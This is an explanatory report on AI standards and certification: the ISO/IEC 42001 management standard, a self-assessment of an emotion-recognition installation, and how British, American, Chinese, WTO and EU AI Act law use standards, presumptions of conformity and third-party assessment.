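*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes an assessment of a system instead of a company. The system is the software behind an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's face and the film changes with the viewer's emotions. The EU's AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk.

The researchers used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, which is a long questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors collect evidence on each criterion and use it to argue that the system is trustworthy. The researchers had tried this before on the original software, but could only list its faults because nobody maintained it any longer. This time they rebuilt the model,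 assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 54% of the time, which looks tolerable when guessing would give 25%. But testing showed that its average confidence was only about 27%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, was 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four answers. The model rated all four emotions as almost equally likely and picked whichever was slightly ahead. The earlier assessment, based on documents, had missed this. The data also had no labels for age, sex or race, which made it impossible to check for bias.

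The researchers added a third set of photographs, used software to label the people in them, and trained a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the assessment's 60% minimum, and average confidence rose to 79%. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces, 67% for Asian faces and 62% for Black faces, which the researchers judged acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, it was 46%. The researchers couldn't find more photographs of old people and considered this age group a minor part of the installation's audience, so they recorded the problem as a known limitation. The model passed the assessment on reliability and fairness.

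This is good evidence that testing a system against a detailed list can expose faults that don't show up in the paperwork, and that the list can help developers fix them. The pass itself is much weaker evidence, because Autischer and colleagues assessed their own system on only two of the catalogue's six dimensions and, for lack of time, left out others that also carried medium risk. They also made the judgement that a gap of eight percentage points between races is acceptable. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of photographs, so part of the improvement may not be real. If the new model's 79% confidence is an average over all its answers, the model is overconfident, since only 68% of them are right.

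They also could not show that the system complied with the AI Act, because the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it does not replace the assessment procedure that the law requires. They add that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't establish compliance either, because it concerns the organisation rather than the system.

The two kinds of check could therefore produce different results for the same system. A museum with excellent records could have run the first model under a certified management system, and the improved model could belong to a studio with no management system.

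### Who is certified, and does it change what they do?

Several large AI developers hold certificates. According to AWS, its certificate of November 2024 covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from various developers. The auditors' first annual visit, a year later, produced no findings. An outsider can't tell whether this is because AWS manages these services very well or because the audit was not very thorough. AI CERTs also lists Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic as holders. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025 and adds IBM, for its Granite models.

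Many organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 mainly use AI rather than develop it. KPMG (2025) announced a certificate for its international entity, after several of its national firms had received theirs. SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) reports one for Bahrain's Council of Representatives. A parliamentary chamber and a developer of frontier models can hold certificates to the same standard, though their risks have almost nothing in common.

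There seems to be no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's annual figures, lists 1,474,118 certificates for quality management and 96,709 for information security, but does not include ISO/IEC 42001. According to Explore Agentic, the consultancy BCG announced in January 2026 that it was among the first hundred organisations certified worldwide. More may have been certified by then if BCG was slow to announce it, but the total was probably still tiny compared with those for the older standards.

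Certification is likely to grow, because more certifiers are entering the market. In September 2025 UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation and another 12 in progress, and was observing auditors at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. By March 2026, BSI had accreditation from British, Dutch and American bodies (BSI, 2026).

No published study appears to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones, so nobody knows whether certification makes a company's AI safer. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in language-model applications, calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites work by Biroğul as showing that adopting the standard can improve an organisation's ethical AI governance practices. Better practices among adopters wouldn't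 prove that certification makes AI safer, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate. A convincing study would track incidents at both kinds of company over several years, which would require uncertified companies to report theirs too.

### The gap for frontier models and agents

A frontier developer that follows ISO/IEC 42001 properly must assess possible consequences for societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. For a powerful model, such misuse surely includes attempts to use it for cyberattacks or weapons. But the standard sets no point at which the developer must stop. It names no dangerous capabilities and sets no required safeguards for models that have them, and it lets the developer decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

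Certification could still help check whether frontier developers follow their published safety policies, in which they promise to run certain tests before releasing a model. The second stage of an audit is meant to confirm that a client follows its own policies, so if the safety policy falls within the scope, an auditor could find that the developer skipped a test. But the public might never hear of it, because the certifier must normally keep what it learns confidential. A developer can also conform to its safety policy when that policy is weak.

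The text of ISO/IEC 42001 has not changed since 2023. European standards bodies adopted it in March 2026, and the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* reproduces it unchanged. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* reports no amendment published or planned for 2026. Over the same period, AI products went from mostly answering questions to carrying out long tasks on their own. An agent that can spend money or change records creates risks that a chatbot does not.

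Some of SC 42's newer projects, on red-teaming language models and on data management for agents, deal more directly with the AI itself. EN 18286, the European quality management standard, is again mainly about the organisation. Private groups have moved faster on agents. One example is AIUC-1, an American standard that includes technical testing.

Certifiers may also start to combine the two kinds of check. ISO (2025) says ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of wider schemes for certifying AI products, and the draft ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to help people design such schemes. An assessor could then audit the energy supplier's management and also test its agent on a few hundred emergencies, with a pass mark agreed beforehand. For a frontier model, a committee would have to agree which capabilities are too dangerous and which tests reliably detect them. The science of testing may not yet be good enough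 for that.

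## In what ways can law make use of standards?

A legislature can ignore standards, make one compulsory, or choose from several arrangements in between. These arrangements differ in who has to prove what when something goes wrong, what happens when a committee revises the standard, and who is responsible if the standard turns out to be too weak.

### Standards in place of law

The link between law and standards is weakest where no law covers the subject and companies follow a standard because customers expect it or because they have promised to. Most AI companies that hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are in this position. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, works similarly.

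Here a company doesn't have to prove anything to an authority. If the committee tightens the standard, the company can adopt the new edition or let its certificate lapse. General law still applies, so a company that lies about a certificate may be liable for misleading its customers. But nobody had a duty to set a strong standard, so nobody is accountable if it is weak.

Britain tests frontier models on this basis. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) praised the work of the government's AI Security Institute but noted that it relies on developers' cooperation. That does not guarantee the institute access to a model before release, or prompt notice of incidents. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer can currently release it anyway.

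### Guidance that names standards

A regulator can also name a standard in its guidance as a good way to comply with a law it already enforces. This is the UK's main approach to AI. A white paper of March 2023 set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. AI systems should work safely and reliably and resist attack, people should be able to find out how they reach their results, and they should treat people fairly. Someone should also be accountable for each system, and people it harms should have a way to challenge its decisions.

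The white paper suggested standards for each principle, including ISO/IEC 42001 for accountability and ISO/IEC TR 24027, the technical report on bias, for fairness. Ministers' February 2024 guidance to regulators kept the five principles and, as Rhode notes, pointed to government guidelines as well as international standards.

Suppose a job applicant believes that an employer's AI system rejected her because of her race. Under the Equality Act 2010, she must prove facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination before the employer has to disprove it. The tribunal can still find against the employer if it shows that it measured bias by a recognised method, and she can't win just by showing that the employer never consulted the technical report. Her main difficulty is proving those initial facts, since she can't see how the system scored her. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to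 the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposes reversing the burden of proof in such cases, putting the AI principles into law, and requiring bias assessments for high-risk systems.

Regulators can update guidance easily, because they can name a new edition of a standard without going to Parliament. But guidance easily goes out of date if nobody updates it. The February 2024 guidance, for example, came out more than a year before ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment. If a named standard proves inadequate, the company is still liable under the underlying law, and the regulator's reputation suffers somewhat.

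The approach also depends on regulators having the staff to use it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counted at least 13 British regulators with responsibilities for AI in February 2026, none dedicated to it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates its enforcement. It also objected that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have less power to prevent harm. This is a serious problem for the guidance route, because a bank or hospital usually has a regulator that can send it guidance, but the developer of its AI model may not.

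### The promised British AI bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won the election but had produced no bill by December 2026. A witness quoted in evidence published by the UK Parliament described a delayed consultation and a plan to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would have left out systems such as ChatGPT.

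Ministers have not ruled legislation out. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee in September 2026 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that Narayan also said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". One of his arguments was that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this was overstated, since copyright owners mostly enforce their rights by suing. In any case, companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and British copyright law does little about the safety of a model trained abroad.

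Parliament's human rights committee called in September for an AI bill and a new regulator. In November its business committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including undefined risk thresholds, no independent verification of safety claims and no power to halt deployment. It recommended a combination of measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, complained that the government had not replied, so its signatories may have drafted it before then or missed the response.

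On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the clearest account of the government's position to the Liaison Committee, senior MPs who question the prime minister. He indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passes its own AI law. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit, under the British presidency. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he lists four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts doing the verification might work inside the AI companies.

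According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These proposals will come from a government institute rather than an ISO committee, and it isn't yet clear who would adopt them or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

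Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the 2027 summit, but the government has set no timetable for a bill. If it waits for the summit, a British law on frontier AI is very unlikely to take effect before late 2028.

### Conditions in government contracts

A government can require its suppliers to meet standards that it does not impose on everyone. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call this the "power of the purse", as opposed to the power to make laws. If a contract requires a standard, bidders have the burden of proving that they meet it, and the agency can choose another supplier without going to court if the evidence is poor.

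The contract will usually name an edition of the standard, so a later revision won't apply until the parties amend the contract or the agency buys again. If the system fails even though it meets the standard, the supplier may still have fulfilled the contract, and the agency will have to explain to the public why it chose that standard.

California has been tightening its conditions for AI vendors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) mentions that companies seeking state contracts must address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. Like the management standards, these conditions specify which risks a vendor must address, but not necessarily how well it must address them. An agency could go further by naming a product standard, such as BS 30440 for healthcare AI.

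Procurement requirements do not affect a developer that does not want to sell to governments. This limit may matter less for frontier AI than for other technologies, since the largest developers sell to governments. California's agencies, for example, have access to Anthropic's Claude.

### Evidence of reasonable care

Someone injured by a careless company can sue it for negligence. In English and American law, the claimant normally has to prove that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. A standard is useful evidence of what a reasonable company does, but it doesn't bind the court.

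Courts can hold a company liable even when it followed its industry's usual practice. In 1928, tugs on the American east coast lost their coal barges in a gale that radio forecasts had predicted. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

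The British case, *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, concerned knitting workers exposed to noise of between 85 and 90 decibels, which can damage hearing. A 1972 government code of practice set the limit at 90. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court ruled, by three votes to two, that an ordinary employer could reasonably have relied on the code until the late 1980s. The code's limit was too high to protect everyone, and workers suffered the resulting harm.

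If the customer sued the energy supplier whose certified AI agent failed to recognise signs of carbon monoxide, the supplier would produce its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Her lawyer would reply that the certificate shows the supplier had a process for managing risk, but that a reasonable company would also have tested the agent on emergencies. The lawyer would probably win this argument, because the standard does not specify which tests are enough. A code with a specific number, like the noise code, gives a defendant much more protection.

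A court judges a company by what it should have known at the time, so a later edition of a standard does not make earlier conduct negligent. But a company that ignores a new edition for years will find it harder to argue that it was careful. Courts do not yet seem to have settled how much weight to give an AI certificate.

### Safe harbours in American states

A legislature can decide in advance how much weight a standard will have. It may give companies that follow a named framework a statutory defence, often called a safe harbour. Ohio did this for data breaches in 2018. A company sued over a breach there can defend itself by proving that it reasonably conformed to a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's. When the publisher revises the framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

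The obvious candidate for AI was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence*, said that a growing number of state AI laws presumed that businesses were compliant if they followed federally recognised standards.

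The best-known of these laws, the Colorado AI Act of 2024, required organisations to take reasonable care when they used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could show this care with a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework. The Act would have given organisations a legal incentive to follow a voluntary framework.

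No company ever received this benefit, because Colorado never implemented the Act, as Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) confirms. Critics called the Act too complex and burdensome, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the risk management and impact assessment duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain bad outcomes, and offer a human review where this is commercially reasonable. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it. Colorado is therefore not an example of a state that rewards companies for following the NIST framework.

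The replacement still has a similar provision, which generally treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's existing insurance rules on algorithms. But unlike the NIST framework, those rules are binding and enforced by a regulator.

Texas took a narrower approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. As signed in June 2025, the Act prohibits certain harmful uses of AI and gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation. One way to qualify is to find the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. Because the Act refers to the latest version, NIST can change what a company must do to qualify this way without a vote in the Texas legislature.

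California considered giving much more protection from liability. The first version of Senate Bill 813, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), would have granted civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system that a state-designated private body had certified. An injured person could then have lost even with good proof of carelessness. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that by May 2025 legislators had reduced this immunity to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care. A claimant could still have won, but would have had to rebut that presumption. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes the version enacted in September 2026 as a law on independent verification organisations. News reports of the signing describe how the state will designate these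 organisations and do not mention any protection from liability.

Supporters of a safe harbour argue that companies invest more in safety when they know what the law will accept. This is reasonable if the framework is demanding. But the NIST framework sets no pass marks, so a company could follow it conscientiously and still release a dangerous product. A complete defence would then leave the victim with the loss. A defence that covers only violations the company finds and fixes itself, roughly the Texas approach, carries less of this risk and gives companies a reason to look for faults.

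### Presumption of conformity and compulsory standards

A presumption of conformity applies before anything has gone wrong. A company that has followed the listed standard can sell its product, and an authority that thinks the product breaks the law has to show why. The EU's AI Act relies on this mechanism. Britain also uses it for products such as toys and machinery, where ministers designate the standards. But Britain has no AI law under which they could designate standards for AI.

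With a presumption, a public authority chooses which edition of a standard counts. If a standards committee publishes a weaker or stronger edition, the legal effect doesn't change until the authority lists it. The company is still responsible for its product, and the authority can remove a standard that proves inadequate. The government therefore has a reason to read the standard carefully, and is partly to blame if it doesn't.

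The strongest way for law to use a standard is to make it compulsory. A regulator then has to prove only that a company departed from the standard, and the company can't defend itself by arguing that its own method was just as safe. China has done this with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard in force since September 2025, which specifies how services must label AI-generated content. Labelling suits a compulsory standard because an inspector can see whether a label is there. A compulsory standard for preventing a model from deceiving its users would be much harder to write.

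Revisions to a standard cause problems when the law makes the standard compulsory. US federal agencies that write a private standard into a regulation must name a particular edition, and later editions have no legal effect until the agency changes its rule. This keeps lawmaking with public bodies, but the rule can fall years behind the current edition. If the law instead adopted every new edition automatically, a private committee could change people's legal duties without the agreement of any elected body. Under either method, the legislature is responsible for a bad compulsory standard because it has made the standard law.

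A government can require an audit without using an outside standard, as New York City does. A city law passed in 2021 prohibits employers from using automated tools for employment decisions unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The city's own rules require the auditor to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. They don't set a maximum difference, so an employer can publish results showing a large one and continue to use the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

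### How trade rules favour international standards

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations for products on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete. A member can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety. If a regulation serves such an aim and follows the standard, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless they can show otherwise.

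Peru won a case on this point in 2002. The European Communities had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, although an international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for related species with a qualifier such as the country of origin. The WTO's appeal judges held that Peru had to prove the international standard would serve Europe's aims, and that Peru had done so.

A country that bases its rules for AI products on an ISO standard is therefore safer from challenge than one that writes its own. But this pressure has limits. The agreement covers goods, such as a medical scanner with AI inside, and probably does not cover a chatbot provided over the internet, which looks more like a service. Each member can also choose its own level of protection, so a government that wanted pass marks for dangerous capabilities could argue that a management standard without them would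 not achieve its aim. And since the WTO's appeal body lost its quorum in December 2019, a country that loses a case has been able to block the result by appealing.

The commercial motive for using standards in law may be stronger than the legal one. Faveri and colleagues argue that using the same standards in different countries' laws makes trade easier, helps new firms enter the market and discourages companies from moving to countries with the weakest rules. Rhode cites a Brazilian AI bill from 2020 that pointed to international standards for technical measures. But if countries rely on a shared standard that does not deal with frontier models, their laws will all have the same gap.

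### Do voluntary standards prepare the way for law or delay it?

Supporters of standards say they help legislators because a committee works out the vocabulary and methods, and companies try them, before a legislature attaches legal consequences to what works. Critics answer that voluntary standards let governments appear to be acting and let companies argue that legislation is premature until the standards are finished. AI standards may never be finished, so companies could keep making this argument indefinitely.

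The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, opposed California's two AI audit laws of September 2026. It argued that California would be creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In its comments on SB 813, BSA also said that the state should first establish where independent verification is necessary, and that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers.

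The complaint about qualifications is fair, since an audit by an incompetent firm could be worse than none. But it is a reason to write better qualifications, and legislators passed the laws anyway, leaving time to work out the details. The second law, AB 1405, gives the state until 1 January 2029 to set up a register of AI auditors, and from that date unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both laws, so not all of the industry wanted a delay. In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker also signed a law that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year.

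Colorado is a harder case for the supporters. The state had written an existing voluntary framework into its law, yet legislators removed the duties that the framework was meant to help companies meet. According to the available accounts, they did so because of the law's complexity, industry opposition and the lawsuit. The framework doesn't seem to have weakened the law, but it didn't make the law workable enough to keep those duties in place.

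The first draft of California's SB 813 is the best evidence that standards can weaken law. Injured Californians could already sue a careless developer, and the draft would have made developers with a private certificate immune from those suits. The danger came from that immunity, and a legislature can use certification without granting it.

The critics have a stronger case on delay in Britain, where officials have been pointing regulators to AI standards since 2023 and there is still no bill. Ministers justify this by citing existing regulators and the need for international agreement, not by claiming that standards are sufficient, and a government without any AI standards might well have given the same reasons. But the voluntary arrangements do make it easier for the government to wait, because the AI Security Institute can test models and regulators can issue guidance while Parliament does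 nothing. British developers have no equivalent of the date after which California's auditors must register, whether or not the standards committees have finished.

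## How has the EU built standards into its AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets out in general terms what high-risk AI systems must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, but by December 2026 only one of them, quality management, had a standard with legal effect. By then the EU had also postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, partly because the other standards were late.

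### From legal requirement to cited standard

The EU has regulated toys and many other products in this way since 1985, and the AI Act extends the method to software. Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are deliberately general. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure.

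The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request that specifies which legal requirements need standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, its officials attend the committee's meetings to spot problems early but take no part in the drafting.

Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine this annex (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). The annex matters because a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply only with the legal requirements the standard covers. If a standard covers logging but not cybersecurity, a company that follows it is not presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements.

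After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission reviews its content and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction that withholds the legal effect from part of it.

Once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, so it does not have to defend its whole method if an authority challenges it.

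A company may also use its own method, as long as it meets the legal requirements. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof, and every assessor would have to judge unfamiliar evidence that is hard to compare with other providers'. That would be expensive for both, which is why late standards have caused so much trouble even though the law doesn't formally depend on them.

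### The fallback in Article 41

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, deliver something that doesn't match the request, or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. A company that follows the common specifications gets the same presumption as one that follows a cited standard.

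Common specifications bind companies more tightly than harmonised standards do. A company can ignore a harmonised standard without explanation, but a provider who departs from common specifications must justify the alternative, according to *Article 41*, the European Commission's online guide to the provision. The Commission must repeal its specifications if harmonised standards later replace them.

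CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, so the Commission could argue that it may now adopt common specifications instead, but it does not appear to have done so. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex, common specifications are an exceptional measure, and the Commission should consider whether a delay is due to the technical complexity of the standard. In practice, the Commission would also need much the same experts who are already writing the standards, and they would face the same unsolved problems in testing AI.

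### Who needs an outside assessor

A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. Article 43 sets out two main procedures. In "internal control", the provider checks its own system and paperwork. In the other, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Under Annex VII, the body also keeps the quality management system under surveillance afterwards.

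The procedure depends on why the system counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, and AI that performs a safety function in a product covered by those laws can also be high-risk.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III): remote identification of people, sorting them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions | A notified body. The provider may do it instead if it has fully applied cited standards or common specifications. |
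| The other seven areas of Annex III: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes | The provider |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

The law therefore creates much less work for assessors than one might expect from the term "high-risk". A bank's credit-scoring system and a university's exam-marking system can both reach the market without outside assessment. According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited third-party assessment, at least at first, because certifiers had little experience of AI outside product safety. The Commission can later extend it to the other seven areas if self-assessment works badly and there are enough competent notified bodies.

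Harmonised standards will further reduce the amount of compulsory third-party assessment. At present no cited standard covers Articles 9 to 15, so providers of biometric AI cannot qualify for self-assessment. If the high-risk rules applied today, the emotion-reading art installation that its own researchers assessed would need a notified body. Once the Commission has cited the full set of standards, the installation's makers could follow them and assess it themselves.

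Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Until those exist, the manufacturer has to pay a notified body for an assessment.

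Certifiers may not profit from every new standard. BSI, which was preparing to seek designation as a notified body under the Act, could lose customers who are required to use such a body when the standards its experts helped to write take effect, though some might return voluntarily.

A provider that does need a notified body can normally choose any one, and pays for the assessment. There are two exceptions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The second exception, added by the 2026 amendment, covers high-risk systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment and must delegate the work to a notified body. The provider still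 pays, but the notified body acts for the Commission, which can remove it if it does poor work. This should make the notified body less anxious to please the provider. However, the rule excludes AI in regulated products, so it will mostly affect biometrics, and few systems will qualify.

The amendment also deals with a shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may assess AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, if earlier checks confirmed their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

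### A CV-screening tool, with and without a standard

Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that scores CVs and passes the best twenty to a recruiter. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, names CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The company plans to release a new product in January 2028, after its duties have started. It would have to do roughly the following:

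1. List the ways the tool could harm applicants, such as marking down women who took career breaks, reduce these risks, and test the tool against measures chosen beforehand.
2. Check the training data for gaps and bias. The Act lets the company use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions.
3. Build in logs and controls so that a recruiter can understand a score and overrule it, and write instructions for employers.
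4. Test accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
5. Write the technical documentation and run a quality management system.
6. Carry out internal control, in which the company's own staff compare the quality system, the documentation and the development process with the Act.
7. Sign an EU declaration of conformity, register the tool in an EU database and apply the CE marking.

In testing, the company finds that the tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. It has to decide whether it can sell the tool.

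Without a cited standard, the company chooses a measure of bias, decides how large a gap it will accept and writes down its reasons. If a rejected applicant complains and the national authority investigates, the company has to persuade officials that its measure, test data and limit were all good enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give it no presumption of conformity.

If there were a cited standard on data and bias, the company would follow the standard's method and keep the records it requires. The authority would then presume that the company had met the legal requirement, and would need evidence to conclude otherwise.

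The standard might still not settle whether the six-point gap is acceptable. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for AI in general can't set thresholds that make sense in every sector, since an error rate that people tolerate in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to set the methods and narrower ones to set the limits for particular uses. None of the ten subjects on the Commission's list is specific to recruitment. So the company could have strong legal protection for the way it measured bias but very little for its decision to sell the tool despite the gap.

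Nobody outside the company has to check the tool before employers start using it, whether or not there is a standard. The tool's CE marking is the company's own statement that it has complied. An employer who has seen CE markings on medical devices, where a notified body has often been involved, could easily overestimate what the marking shows here.

According to the German engineering association VDE, a substantial modification to an AI system requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance.

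The company could avoid most of this for a while by releasing the product a few weeks earlier. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 until its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for use by public authorities, the provider must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Product law commonly makes this kind of concession so that older products, such as lifts, do not all have to be recalled. For AI, it gives companies a reason to launch in November 2027 and then argue that their later updates are minor.

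### How the standards fell behind the law

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but they missed that too.

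The first deadline was always ambitious because legislators were still negotiating the Act when the request went out. The final text did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024. The committee therefore spent more than a year writing standards for a law that could still change, and had nine months left once it knew the exact wording.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts would finish six delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry (the stage at which national bodies comment and vote) could be published without the usual second vote. This saves months, but national members lose their usual vote on the final text, and experts outside the small group have less say.

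In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the central idea as starting the high-risk duties only when standards and other support were available. The proposal set December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible start dates. This plan would have given private standards bodies considerable influence over when a public law took effect, and companies that wanted a later start would have had a reason to drag out the committee work.

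Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, dropped the link and turned the latest dates into fixed ones. They adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, instead of 2 August 2027.

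The rest of the timetable was largely unchanged. EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August.

In the amendment's preamble, the legislators blame late standards and also delays in setting up national authorities and providing guidance. The Commission was supposed to explain by 2 February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, but Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reported that it would miss that date. As a result, a company in the spring of 2026 could have lacked both a standard to follow and official guidance on whether it needed one.

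The amendment also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for documents that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. These documents should build on the AI standards that the Commission has cited, but it has cited only one so far.

### What the first cited standard covers

EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have under Article 17 of the Act. Germany's public enquiry on the draft ran until 20 April 2026 (DIN, 2026), and CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission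 announced the citation five days later (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for all sectors that covers governance, control over a system's life cycle, documentation, and consistency in development and maintenance. The Commission wanted a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires.

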